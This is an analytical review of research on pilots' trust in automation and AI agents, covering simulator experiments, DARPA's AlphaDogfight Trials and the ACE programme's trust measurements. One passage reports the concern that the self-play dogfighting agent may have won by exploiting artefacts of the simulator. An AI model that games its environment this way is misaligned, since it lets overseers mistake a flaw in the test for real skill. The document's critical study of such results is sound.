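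*Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 57 measures of trust. Scientists rated the quality of the research behind each measure, and military pilots rated how well it would suit their work. The review recommends 28 of the measures, recommends another 23 with caution and rejects 6. These are judgements about published research, and the review calls for tests of how the measures perform in operation.

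### Why average compliance does not measure calibration

Compliance is easy to count, but a pilot who accepts advice about as often as it is right is not necessarily well calibrated, because they may be accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. Suppose 80 of a system's 100 recommendations are right. The table compares two pilots with someone who accepts every recommendation. An error is either accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one.

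| | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 78 | 2 | 80 | 4 |
| Pilot B | 64 | 16 | 80 | 32 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

Two pilots each accept 80 of 100 recommendations from a system that is right 80% of the time. Both look perfectly calibrated by average compliance, but Pilot A makes 4 errors and Pilot B makes 32, counting both wrong recommendations accepted and right ones rejected. Pilot B accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, so this pilot's choices don't depend on whether the advice is right. In Lee and See's terms, Pilot B has no resolution. Accepting every recommendation would reduce Pilot B's errors to 20.

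Researchers can avoid this mistake by counting acceptance separately for right and wrong recommendations. Pilot A accepts 97.5% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, a gap of 87.5 percentage points. Pilot B's gap is zero. Even a large gap does not prove that trust is calibrated, because Pilot A may have checked all 100 recommendations against the raw sensor data. Pilot A would then make good decisions without trusting the system much, and would have less time for the rest of the battle. An experiment therefore needs to record whether each recommendation was right, whether the pilot accepted it and whether the pilot checked it first.

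### Trusting advice from four uncrewed aircraft

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment at the simulation company CAE that combined all three kinds of measure. Of the 28 participants, 14 were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 had little or no flying experience. They flew an F-16 simulator and used a tablet in the cockpit to direct four collaborative combat aircraft against enemy air defences.

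Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. In each, the uncrewed aircraft detected five possible targets, some of them decoys. Software combined the aircraft's sensor readings into a confidence score, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could look at the readings from each aircraft before deciding, and a message afterwards showed whether they had been right. In two of the missions, participants also had to steer around fishing boats that had turned hostile.

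The experimenters controlled whether the scores were accurate:

- Mission 1 had three bad recommendations, then two good ones.
- Mission 2 had five good recommendations.
- Mission 3 had three good recommendations, then two bad ones.
- Mission 4 had five bad recommendations.

Participants flew the missions in different orders and rated their trust on CONS while flying. If they had not entered a rating for 45 seconds, the scale blinked to remind them. Average trust was 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, where the recommendations were good or started well, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. These averages give more weight to ratings that participants entered soon after learning whether a decision had been right. They also combine pilots with non-pilots, so they are not estimates of trust among pilots alone.

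Trust did not differ significantly between missions 1 and 4, even though the advice improved during mission 1. It also did not differ significantly between missions 2 and 3, even though the advice got worse during mission 3. Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission anchored trust for the rest of it, and that trust started afresh in the next mission. If so, a pilot whose agent gives good advice early in a flight may keep trusting it after its sensors start to fail.

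The evidence for anchoring is weaker than the evidence that bad advice lowers trust. Three of the five recommendations came before the change, so an average over the whole mission would reflect the early ones most even if trust adjusted later. Comparing ratings from just before the change with ratings from well after it would test anchoring more directly. The sequences listed above for missions 3 and 4 come from the paper's results, but its design table gives different ones, with all five recommendations in mission 3 bad. The high trust in mission 3 suggests that the sequences in the results are correct.

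CONS ratings did not correlate significantly with performance, but scores on the Trust Perception Scale, which participants filled in after each mission, did. These scores had a correlation of 0.41 with how accurately participants told targets from decoys and 0.48 with how often they followed recommendations. In their discussion, Scielzo and Lin describe both trust measures as related to performance, but their results support this only for the questionnaire. Participants answered it after finding out how many targets they had got right, so a successful mission may have raised their trust scores, which could explain the correlations. The correlations also come from about 80 missions by only 28 people, so they are less certain than correlations from 80 independent results would be.

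The two trust measures had a correlation of 0.59, so they shared about a third of their variation. Scielzo and Lin take this as support for CONS, but the two measures could still differ considerably for the same mission.

Scielzo and Lin counted compliance as a measure of effectiveness, even when the advice was wrong. A participant who followed all five bad recommendations in mission 4 would have scored 100% for effectiveness while getting every target wrong. Participants appropriately followed fewer recommendations when the advice was bad, but they also identified targets less accurately. Lower trust protects a pilot only if the pilot has a better way to decide, and the alternative here was to interpret the separate sensor readings while flying an F-16.

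Participants wore a wrist sensor for heart signals and skin conductance, but only the pilots' heart data was usable, because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the sensor's wireless connection and experimenters made mistakes in collecting the data. Scielzo and Lin compared heart rates within 30 seconds of each feedback message with heart rates at other times, and found a statistically significant difference. The difference was only about 7% of a standard deviation and may reflect the excitement of an attack or of hearing the result, so it does not show that heart rate tracks trust.

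### One faulty drone among four

A pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft has to decide whether a fault in one is a reason to trust the others less. Mator and Piper describe two theories of how people make this judgment. In component-specific trust, people judge each machine on its own record. The other theory is system-wide trust, in which one unreliable machine also lowers trust in the reliable ones. Researchers call this contagion or the pull-down effect. Keller and Rice had found it in a 2009 experiment, but research on the effect had not used experienced pilots.

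Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, which Dolan (2024) describes in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen active and retired pilots, with experience in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, each flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator while monitoring four drones. One drone made an error in four of the scenarios, and all four drones worked properly in the other two. Each pilot therefore made 24 observations of a drone, four of which involved an error.

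The fault was that a drone fell behind in formation and then corrected itself. According to Mator and Piper, pilots had 20 seconds to report it, after which a simulated battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, pilots chose one drone to strike an important ground target. They also rated their trust in the drones and how mentally demanding each one had been. In some scenarios, all four drones were the same type. In others, two were "SNAKE" drones and two were "LION" drones, to test whether pilots would be less likely to blame a different type of aircraft.

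The faulty drone did not significantly reduce trust in the others, so the results support component-specific trust. Pilots found the faulty drone more mentally demanding than the reliable ones, and higher trust went with lower workload. Whether the drones were the same type made no significant difference. Dolan quotes Lyons as saying that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the drones' types, and that other researchers need to repeat the study because the sample was small.

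With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a moderate spread of distrust from the faulty drone to the others. The fault was also easy to trace to one drone, because pilots could see which aircraft had fallen behind and would hear about it if they didn't notice. A pilot who sees only that a strike has failed may not know which aircraft's sensor was responsible, and could reasonably trust all of them less.

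Pilots can also be right to let distrust of one drone spread to the others. If a drone lags because of a damaged engine, there is little reason to distrust the others, but if the cause is an error in software that all four share, the other three are likely to fail in the same conditions. A pilot who still trusts them as much as before then trusts them too much. To find out whether pilots can tell these cases apart, an experiment would need to include both kinds of fault and give pilots some evidence of the cause.

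### High reliability against low reliability

If trust follows trustworthiness, people should trust a more reliable system more. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 22 US Army drone operators. In an hour-long simulated mission, the operators operated a Gray Eagle drone's camera to search a crowded area for an important target. A separate system alerted them to possible enemy armoured vehicles, and they had to check each alert and report whether a vehicle was there. The alerts were right 90% of the time for 11 operators and 70% of the time for the other 11.

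Neither of two standard trust questionnaires showed a significant difference between the groups, but two individual questions did. Operators with the 90% system agreed more strongly that it "analyzes problems consistently" and that, when uncertain, they believed it rather than themselves. With so many questions compared, a few differences are likely to arise by chance.

Wilson and colleagues expected a difference of one standard deviation, based on earlier experiments, but found one of less than 0.2. They planned for 34 participants, but the pandemic disrupted recruitment. With 11 people in each group, the experiment had about a 40% chance of missing even a true difference of one standard deviation. They also report that reliability affected trust most among the most tired operators, who took part in the evening after a working day of more than 12 hours. That analysis divides 22 people into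 six groups, so its result can only suggest what to study next.

The operators may also have found it hard to tell the two levels apart. Someone who sees ten independent alerts from a system that is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of seeing at least nine correct ones, and nine is the average for the 90% system. The contrast was much sharper in the CAE experiment, where a mission could consist entirely of good or entirely of bad advice, and participants also learned the truth after each decision. These differences probably explain some of the gap between the two results.

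Ranes and colleagues also compared 70% with 90% reliability in their four-task experiment, and the aviators used the automation about equally in both conditions. They suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. Equal use could still reflect calibrated trust, because even the 70% automation may have done better than an aviator handling four tasks by hand.

### What a simulator leaves out

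Because nobody can be hurt in these experiments, participants may leave a bad agent in control for longer than they would in a real aircraft. In their ethics statement, Wilson and colleagues describe the procedure as "brief in duration, harmless, painless". Holec, Hockensmith and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Flight Testbed (AFT)*, describe a US Air Force Academy simulator for flying an F-35 alongside autonomous F-16s. They acknowledge that its scenarios do not test the stress of combat, and call for research in more stressful conditions before anyone uses such aircraft in war.

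The lack of danger in a simulator also affects physiological measures. According to *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a review of the demands on fighter pilots, real flights produce larger changes in heart-rate variability and more anxiety than matched simulator scenarios. A heart signal that accompanied low trust in the simulator might therefore appear in flight because the pilot is afraid, even if the pilot's trust in the agent hasn't changed. Researchers would need to recheck the signal in flight before using it to measure trust there.

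The experimenter also sets the failure rate, so the system's trustworthiness is known exactly, which makes it much easier to judge whether people rely on it correctly. But to collect enough data in an hour or two, researchers have to make failures common. Across the four CAE missions, half of the 20 recommendations were bad. If the system had failed once in 1,000 recommendations, only about 2% of participants would have seen a failure. Experiments with frequent failures show how people respond to unreliable systems, but they are much weaker evidence about a pilot who has seen an agent work hundreds of times and has stopped expecting it to fail.

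Failures that an experimenter chooses may also lack the pattern of real ones. A real sensor might confuse decoys with targets mainly at long range or in bad weather, and an experienced pilot could learn to distrust it in those conditions. If an experimenter makes the first three recommendations wrong, there may be no such pattern to learn. The experiment could then underestimate how well a pilot would tell good advice from bad with a real system, or overestimate it if the planted errors are unusually obvious.

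Participants also spend little time with the automation. The aviators in the four-task experiment used it for a total of about 20 minutes, and the CAE missions totalled at most an hour. In the two-month study of adaptive cruise control, drivers' trust levelled off after about five drives. A squadron pilot might fly with an agent for years, hear about its failures from colleagues and receive new versions of its software. An experiment that ends within an afternoon cannot measure how trust changes over that time.

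## The AlphaDogfight Trials

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA ran in 2019 and 2020, AI agents competed in simulated dogfights. The results depended on the agents' own skill, whereas in the simulator experiments researchers chose when the automation failed. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DARPA presented the contest as a step towards trusting such agents.

### How the contest worked

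The trials preceded the main ACE programme and were meant to reduce its risks. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and hosted the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's own account.

Eight teams took part: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They began work in September 2019 and competed in four events:

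- In November 2019 and January 2020, their agents fought opponents that APL had written.
- In May 2020, the agents fought each other online, in an extra round that DARPA added when the pandemic delayed the final.
- On 18–20 August 2020, they fought APL's opponents on the first day and each other on the second. The top four teams played a knockout on the third day, and the champion then fought a human pilot.

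In Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot in a simulated fighter jet*, Colonel Dan Javorsek, the former F-16 pilot who managed ACE, recalls that many of the agents flew into the ground or wandered away from the opponent at the first event. By January, their flying looked like dogfighting. The first event used simulated F-15s and the later ones F-16s (Trevithick, 2020, *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight With Human Fighter*).

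The simulated aircraft ran on JSBSim, open-source software that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and the agent that Lockheed Martin entered. An agent could move the controls 50 times per simulated second. The simulation had no bullets, so an aircraft did damage whenever it pointed its nose within about one degree of an opponent 500 to 3,000 feet away, with more damage at closer range. A fighter lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, an imaginary floor that pilots call the hard deck. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

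APL's opponents ranged from trivial to expert. "Zombie" flew straight and level, like a cruise missile, and "Rosie" made small changes of height and speed at set times. "Bud FSM" recognised the state of the fight and picked a scripted response. "AlphaMav0" had learned to fight by playing against itself.

### Learning by playing earlier versions of itself

AlphaMav0 and the best of the teams' agents used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries control movements, receives a numerical reward when they work, and gradually favours the movements that earned more. A dogfighting agent also needs opponents near its own level. It learns little from repeatedly beating a Zombie, and an expert would shoot it down before it did anything worth rewarding.

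Self-play supplies opponents that improve along with the agent. APL's training software, the Coliseum, works like this:

1. It stores a frozen copy of the agent, which stops learning.
2. The current agent fights the stored copies and learns from the results. The software picks stronger copies more often, using the Elo ratings that rank chess players.
3. From time to time, the software checks what share of these fights the agent wins.
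4. If the share is high enough, the software stores a copy of the improved agent as a new opponent. It can also make the task harder.
5. The agent goes back to training against the larger collection.

The old copies stay in the collection to prevent overfitting, which here means learning to beat one opponent's habits instead of learning to dogfight.

Lockheed Martin's agent first fought easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added earlier versions of the agent and imitations of rival agents as opponents. Heron went further with its agent, Falco, which trained for about five weeks and fought billions of dogfights against a league of 102 different agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, said this variety was why Falco could beat opponents it had never met.

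Pope and colleagues also found that an agent's fights could end differently on a different computer. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on another type of graphics processor. At 50 decisions a second, these differences grew until some wins became losses and some losses became wins, so the agent's overall win rate may hardly have changed. The team fixed this by cutting off the later decimal places. But a real F-16 differs from its mathematical model by much more than a millionth, so a pilot who has watched an agent win a particular simulated fight can't assume it would win the same fight in the air.

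### The final day

In the semi-finals, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2 and Heron beat Aurora 17–2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron against other agents.

Falco's human opponent was a District of Columbia Air National Guard pilot with the call sign "Banger". He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. The five fights began at different altitudes with neither side at an advantage, and Falco won them all. Falco made 15 valid gun attacks and Banger made none, by the commander's count in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s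 Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*.

Banger survived longer each time. He could learn during the event, but DARPA did not allow the agents to, and in the last fight he took Falco down to the hard deck. That would have been a good plan a few months earlier, when Heron's agents were hitting the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had since worked on this weakness, and Falco stayed above the hard deck.

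### Why the head-on attacks worked

Falco won mainly by shooting while the two aircraft flew towards each other. It turned straight at its opponent, fired on the way in and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. If both aircraft fly at 500 miles per hour, they pass through the range of distances at which the simulated gun does damage in about 1.7 seconds.

Bell attributed Falco's aim to smooth control. It adjusted the controls about 10 times a second, while most rivals seemed to do so about 50 times. Aviation Today (2020) quotes him as explaining that, with fewer chances to correct itself, the agent had to choose a path that would keep the opponent in the cone over the next three seconds. When Heron's and Lockheed Martin's agents flew at each other in the final, each damaged the other, but Lockheed Martin's aim slipped outside the cone more often.

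Banger mostly tried to get behind Falco, as F-16 pilots learn to do. C. W. Lemoine, a former F-16 pilot whose analysis appears in The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020), pointed out that Banger did not take head-on shots even when he could.

Pilots have little practice at such shots because training rules forbid them. Air Force pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire from nearly head-on, and the Navy commander describes a similar ban. The rules exist mainly to prevent collisions, but a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may also fly into the debris. The shot is also difficult. The commander estimates that a pilot has about three seconds to judge the range, match the target's plane of motion and aim far enough ahead for the bullets to meet it, while trying to avoid a collision.

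The simulation removed some of this difficulty. Falco did not have to aim ahead of its target, because the cone did damage instantly. It also did not have to decide when to fire. Bell told Aviation Week that data for training an agent to pull the trigger are "really sparse". Falco aimed exceptionally well by the contest's standards, but the contest did not test whether it could hit an aircraft with a real gun.

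Falco also took risks that a pilot might refuse. In Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, Bell says that if the agent sees a 51% chance of a kill as it approaches head-on, it will take it. This is sensible in a game where a loss costs as much as a win gains. Suppose that every failed attack loses the aircraft. An attack with a chance p of success is then worth making only if:

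p > loss / (gain + loss)

The threshold is 50% when the loss and the gain are equal, and 91% when the loss is ten times the gain. A pilot aboard the aircraft will probably set it higher still, so the pilot could be right to take over from Falco even while trusting its aim completely. Bell said that Heron could make the agent more careful of its own safety.

### How the simulation differed from combat

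The simulation left out much of what makes a real dogfight hard, but some of the omissions helped Banger.

| | In the trials | In combat | Whom the difference probably helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the opponent | Exact and complete | Eyes and sensors that can lose or misplace the target | Falco |
| The pilot's view | Virtual-reality headset | The real sky, from a real cockpit | Falco |
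| G-forces | None | Up to about nine times normal gravity | Banger |
| Gun | A cone that does damage without a trigger | Bullets that take time to arrive | Falco |
| Training rules | None | None, but pilots have habits from training | Falco |
| Number of opponents | One | Often several | Unclear, since neither side had to face more |
| Weapons | Gun only | Missiles as well | Unclear |
| Danger | None | Death or capture | Unclear, since it could make a pilot more careful or less accurate |

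Perfect information probably mattered most. If a sensor misplaced the opponent sideways by more than one degree, which is about 50 feet at a range of 3,000 feet and 9 feet at 500 feet, an agent that aimed exactly at the sensor's reported position would do no damage. Banger's headset was supposed to give him the same information as the agent, including range, closing speed and an enlarged outline of the enemy. But he had to read it, decide what to do and move his hands, whereas Falco received it as numbers it could use at once.

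The lack of g-forces, by contrast, favored the human pilot, Banger. In the last fight, both aircraft held a 9 g turn near the hard deck, but Banger was sitting in a simulator and felt none of the strain. The Navy commander once held 9 g in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds, then went home and took a nap.

Training rules did not apply in the trials, just as they would not in a war. This was difficult for Banger, who had spent years flying under them. He explained afterwards that he "may not be comfortable" flying so close to another aircraft, and that the AI would exploit that.

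### The objections, and the organisers' replies

Some critics thought the contest understated the human pilot's ability. Lemoine argued that a keen gamer might have done better than Banger, because real pilots don't practise dogfights in simulators, which lack the noise, forces and field of view they depend on. GTRI (2020), the institute behind Georgia Tech's agent, similarly says that the outcome might have been different if the AI had entered the pilots' world. Bell accepted that the headset put Banger at a disadvantage.

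If these critics are right, Banger's results are a poor estimate of what he could do in a real F-16. His improvement from fight to fight is consistent with this, although he may have been getting used to Falco as much as to the headset. More fights would help separate the two explanations. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* reports that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try to beat the agents.

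Another complaint was that Falco won by flying in ways that would get a human pilot grounded. Javorsek replied that this was "exactly what we want", because the agents could explore tactics that people rule out as too risky. Banger partly agreed, saying that in a real war he would love to have an autonomous system take that shot at the enemy. This reasoning works for an uncrewed aircraft that its owners can accept losing, but not for ACE, which set out to develop agents that fly the aircraft with the pilot inside.

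Javorsek himself raised what may be the most serious doubt. Verdict quotes him as saying that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered, and that there were "some peculiar behaviours" in the fights. Self-play rewards any tactic that wins in the simulator, including one that exploits an error in the simulator, and such an advantage would vanish in a real aircraft. The contest could not settle the matter because every fight used the same simulation.

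The organisers also conceded that giving the agents perfect information was unrealistic. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, said that pilots never have it in actual combat, and DeMay and colleagues list it among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". Lockheed Martin's team planned to train later agents on incomplete and estimated information.

Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office behind ACE, addressed the fear that AI would replace pilots. He said the aim was for the pilot and the AI flying the aircraft to work as a single weapon system.

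### What five wins should do to a pilot's trust

By the clean-record bound, Falco's five wins in five fights support a true win rate above about 55%. If Falco and Banger had been evenly matched, Falco would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. The result is reasonable evidence that Falco was the better fighter under the contest's rules.

The 5–0 score is weak evidence of how much better Falco was than Banger. An agent with a 60% chance of winning each fight would win 5–0 in about 8% of such contests, and one with a 90% chance would do so in only 59%. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Falco had just beaten that agent 16–4, so two agents of very different strength had the same record against human experts.

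Even the 55% figure assumes five independent fights, but all five were against Banger, in one simulator, from the same kind of neutral start. Falco's later wins are a little more impressive because Banger had watched its earlier fights and was adapting to it. But the fights provide no evidence of how Falco would do against a pilot with a different style, or from a position of disadvantage.

A supervising pilot also needs to know whether the agent or the pilot would do better against a third aircraft. Falco's win over Banger does not show which, because fighting styles can work like rock, paper, scissors. An enemy who avoided the head-on pass, or who interfered with Falco's sensors, might lose to Banger and beat Falco.

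The final gave pilots reason to trust some of Falco's abilities more than others. A pilot who watched it had good reason to trust the agent's aim when it had perfect information, and some reason to believe that it would not fly into the ground, but had learned almost nothing about how it would handle poor sensor data, missiles or two opponents, or whether it would protect someone on board. Banger made a similar distinction. After the fights, he said it would show "a lack of integrity" to claim that he did not trust the AI's fine control. He also told reporters that technology can outthink and outreact a human "in a precise, pristine environment".

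Later evidence supports this caution. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall described dogfights between an AI-flown F-16 and a pilot with over 2,000 flight hours as "roughly an even fight", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His remark came without scores, so we can't tell from it how much of its advantage AI had lost since the trials, or why.

### Did anyone measure trust?

From the start, DARPA described the trials as a way to build trust in AI. When it announced the contest, DARPA (2019) quoted Javorsek as saying that "warfighters trust things that work" and that the trials were the first step toward trusting this kind of autonomy. Shortly before the final, DARPA (2020) quoted him as saying that, whoever won, the trials were "all about increasing trust in AI". A Johns Hopkins APL press release described the trials' purpose similarly.

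According to DeMay and colleagues, the trials had to answer three questions, none of them about trust: whether an AI could learn close-range air combat, whether DARPA could attract companies outside the usual defence industry, and whether a contest would speed up development. They answer yes to all three. They also call the results "one way to build humans' confidence", but this is a hope about the results' effect. They report scores and more than 440,000 views on YouTube, but no questionnaire, interviews about trust or comparison of pilots' opinions before and after the trials. Pope and colleagues also call the trials an important step towards trust, but they measured how often their agent won.

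DARPA's statement after the final, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), treats measuring trust as future work. In it, Grayson says that ACE would move on to "measuring pilot trust on actual aircraft".

Javorsek came closest to setting a test when he said he would count the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making intelligent, creative decisions. DARPA could easily have checked this by asking pilots, before and after the broadcast, how often they thought such an agent would win. Asking the same question about fights with imperfect sensors would also have shown whether the broadcast had made anyone trust the agent too much.

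The contest also could not have produced evidence about reliance, because Banger fought against Falco and never supervised it. He could not hand it the controls or take them back. In Lee and See's definition, trust concerns whether a system will help a person achieve their goals, and Falco's task was to stop Banger from achieving his. Javorsek's other description of the aim, to earn "the respect of a fighter pilot", fits what happened better.

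### What officials claimed for the result

Officials disagreed about how much trust the trials justified. David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, made the boldest claim. In a speech opening the competition, before Falco had fought anyone in the final, he said the tools DARPA had developed were "now ready for weapons systems designers" to use.

The fighter pilots who spoke for the programme were more careful. Coffee or Die reports that Mock called the result "a giant leap", but also told viewers that there was "a long way to go" and that the contest was very different from flying a real F-16. He said they had AI that worked "in this limited area, in this specific scenario". In *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020), Javorsek attaches "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" to the result and says that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and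 modeling alone". He estimated that even a perfect, finished system would need about ten years to reach a combat fighter, and expected the technology to appear first in uncrewed aircraft and advanced autopilots.

These statements are compatible if Honey meant only that engineers could start building with the tools, because a method can be ready for designers long before its product is ready to carry a pilot. General James Holmes, who led Air Combat Command, wanted to try AI first in the squadrons that play the enemy in training. He said that it should offer options to pilots before it took full control of an aircraft.

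The caveats became fewer with time. Six days after the final, DARPA called the trials "a phenomenal success", though Javorsek still described the setting as a "limited environment". In March 2021, his slides for a defence conference (Javorsek, 2021, in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*) had a heading saying that the competition "proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat". He still proposed building trust through increasingly realistic experiments, ending with combat aircraft, but he also described it as "not debatable" that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. That may turn out to be true, but the trials didn't test it, because no fight included a human pilot with an AI assistant.

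## Trust measured in flight during mock dogfights

The AlphaDogfight Trials did not measure trust, which was left to the rest of the ACE programme. By 2021, test pilots were riding in a jet that flew mock dogfights, apparently under an agent's control. This exposed them to the g-forces and some of the danger that simulators lack.

### ACE's plan for building trust

DARPA says ACE would measure, calibrate, increase and predict pilots' trust. Increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it. If an agent performs worse than pilots believe, raising their trust makes it less well calibrated. Taylor likewise notes that a system for calibrating trust must sometimes tell the pilot to trust the agent less.

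The programme planned to build trust through increasingly realistic trials. Under the original call for proposals, which Defence Innovation Network's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* reproduces, trials would move from simulation to small drones and then to aircraft like those in service. Javorsek's 2021 slides added an L-39 trainer jet between the drones and an F-16D. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes harder simulated fights, in which two friendly F-16s with guns and missiles faced one enemy. Javorsek said these fights helped build trust because they tested whether agents obeyed the rules against firing when a friendly aircraft was in the way.

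In February 2022, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) reported that DARPA was inviting proposals for the full-scale aircraft. DARPA then dropped its plan to use small drones first and put its agents straight into the X-62A, which DARPA says saved a year or more. The drones would have let pilots see how an agent's flying changed outside the simulator before anyone had to sit in an aircraft it controlled.

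SoarTech led a separate group of contractors working on trust, with support from Collins Aerospace, United Technologies Research Center and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. Their flights began well before any ACE agent controlled the X-62A, so the measurements of pilots' trust and agents' performance came from different aircraft. In January 2023, the Air Force Test Pilot School went back to simulators for a "Trust Capstone" event meant to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned to follow it with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year.

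### Time per disengagement

ACE borrowed one of its main measures from developers of self-driving cars. They divide the distance a car has driven by the number of times its human supervisor took over, which gives miles per disengagement. ACE divided an agent's flying time by the number of takeovers to get time per disengagement. An agent that flies for 45 minutes with three takeovers has a time per disengagement of 15 minutes.

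Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, explains that a human supervisor lets developers put many cars on the road before the software is finished, so they can collect performance data and build trust at the same time. He contrasts the car industry's 20 years, thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles with air combat's single test aircraft and "very few" flight hours. He proposed equipping whole squadrons for supervised tests and collecting thousands of flight hours.

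A short programme of flights gives only a rough estimate of the average time between takeovers. If takeovers occur at random at a constant average rate, three in 45 minutes is consistent with a true average of about 5 to 73 minutes. Edwards Air Force Base reports that pilots never had to switch the AI off during the X-62A's dogfights. With no takeovers, the measured average has no finite value, but its 95% lower bound is about a third of the total flight time. Ten hours without a takeover would therefore support an average of at least 3.3 hours. Javorsek quotes 275 million miles as the distance needed to prove that a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. By the same rule, that many miles without a failure would support an average of at least 92 million miles between failures.

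More hours would make the figure more precise without making it a measure of trust. Imagine three pilots who each supervise an agent for an hour, during which it makes four serious mistakes:

- The first pilot takes over at each mistake, for a time per disengagement of 15 minutes.
- The second is absorbed in the wider battle, notices one mistake and takes over once, for a figure of 60 minutes.
- The third takes over during four harmless turns and misses all four mistakes, for a figure of 15 minutes.

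The second pilot appears to have trusted the agent most, but was mainly inattentive. The first and third pilots have the same figure, although one made the right decision every time and the other never did. Few takeovers can also reflect calibrated trust, if the agent is flying well. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know when a takeover was warranted and whether the pilot was watching at the time.

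The problem is smaller for cars, because a test driver's main job is to watch the road, whereas ACE deliberately gave the pilot something else to do. Javorsek cites a 2016 report by the research organisation RAND to argue that miles alone are not enough to build trust and that the operator must also be engaged. In his slides, he proposes dividing the pilot's attention between a mission commander's task and a partly automated dogfight, and using eye tracking in the helmet to see where that attention goes.

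### The instrumented jet and the battle task

The trust flights used the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer that the Iowa laboratory had fitted with sensors. The University of Iowa's *OPL helps DARPA capture 'trust data' for new AI dogfighting* (2021) announced the work in March of that year. Aerospace Testing International describes how the arrangement worked:

1. An AI generated commands for the flight controls.
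2. A safety pilot in the front cockpit carried them out by hand.
3. The evaluation pilot, whose trust the researchers were studying, sat behind and experienced the manoeuvres as though the AI were flying.
4. Sensors recorded the evaluation pilot's physiological responses, head direction and gaze.

The evaluation pilot also had to manage a battle. *Designing HMI for Mission Assessment of Human-Machine Teaming* (Dideriksen, Avakian and Schnell, 2022) describes one such task, from a project that used an L-29 with an agent in the same role. The pilot directed up to four uncrewed aircraft to defend against cruise missiles, while naval officers at desktop simulators reported threats by radio. Simulation software connected to the jet's avionics supplied the uncrewed aircraft, and the airborne pilot saw most of the battle on a screen.

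Dideriksen and colleagues estimated workload from the heart's electrical signal, on a scale from 1 to 10. They treated 1 to 3 as too little work, 4 to 6 as about right and 7 to 10 as too much. Such a score can help identify pilots who rely on the agent only because they are overloaded.

The researchers' pilot score combined missile accuracy with the danger the pilot posed to the enemy, minus the danger the enemy posed to the pilot. They calculated danger from the distance between the aircraft and the directions they were pointing. Since the agent steered the pilot's aircraft, a good score could partly reflect the agent's flying. They did not score the agent separately, and their list of variables recorded it only as "on or off". Such data can show how a pilot performed with an agent, but not whether the agent deserved the pilot's trust.

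### What simulated autonomy gains and hides

In simulated autonomy, a human moves the controls while the participant treats the aircraft as if a machine were flying it. This let researchers study trust in flight before they had an aircraft that an agent could control. Converting a jet takes much longer than simulating autonomy. For the planned L-39, the company Calspan first had to model how the aircraft flew, so that an agent could predict its own manoeuvres, and then modify the jet to accept the agent's commands.

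A human at the controls also makes the flights safer, because the safety pilot can refuse a command that would endanger the aircraft. Researchers can plan mistakes too. For example, a safety pilot could fly the same late turn for every participant, which would combine some of the control of a simulator experiment with real motion.

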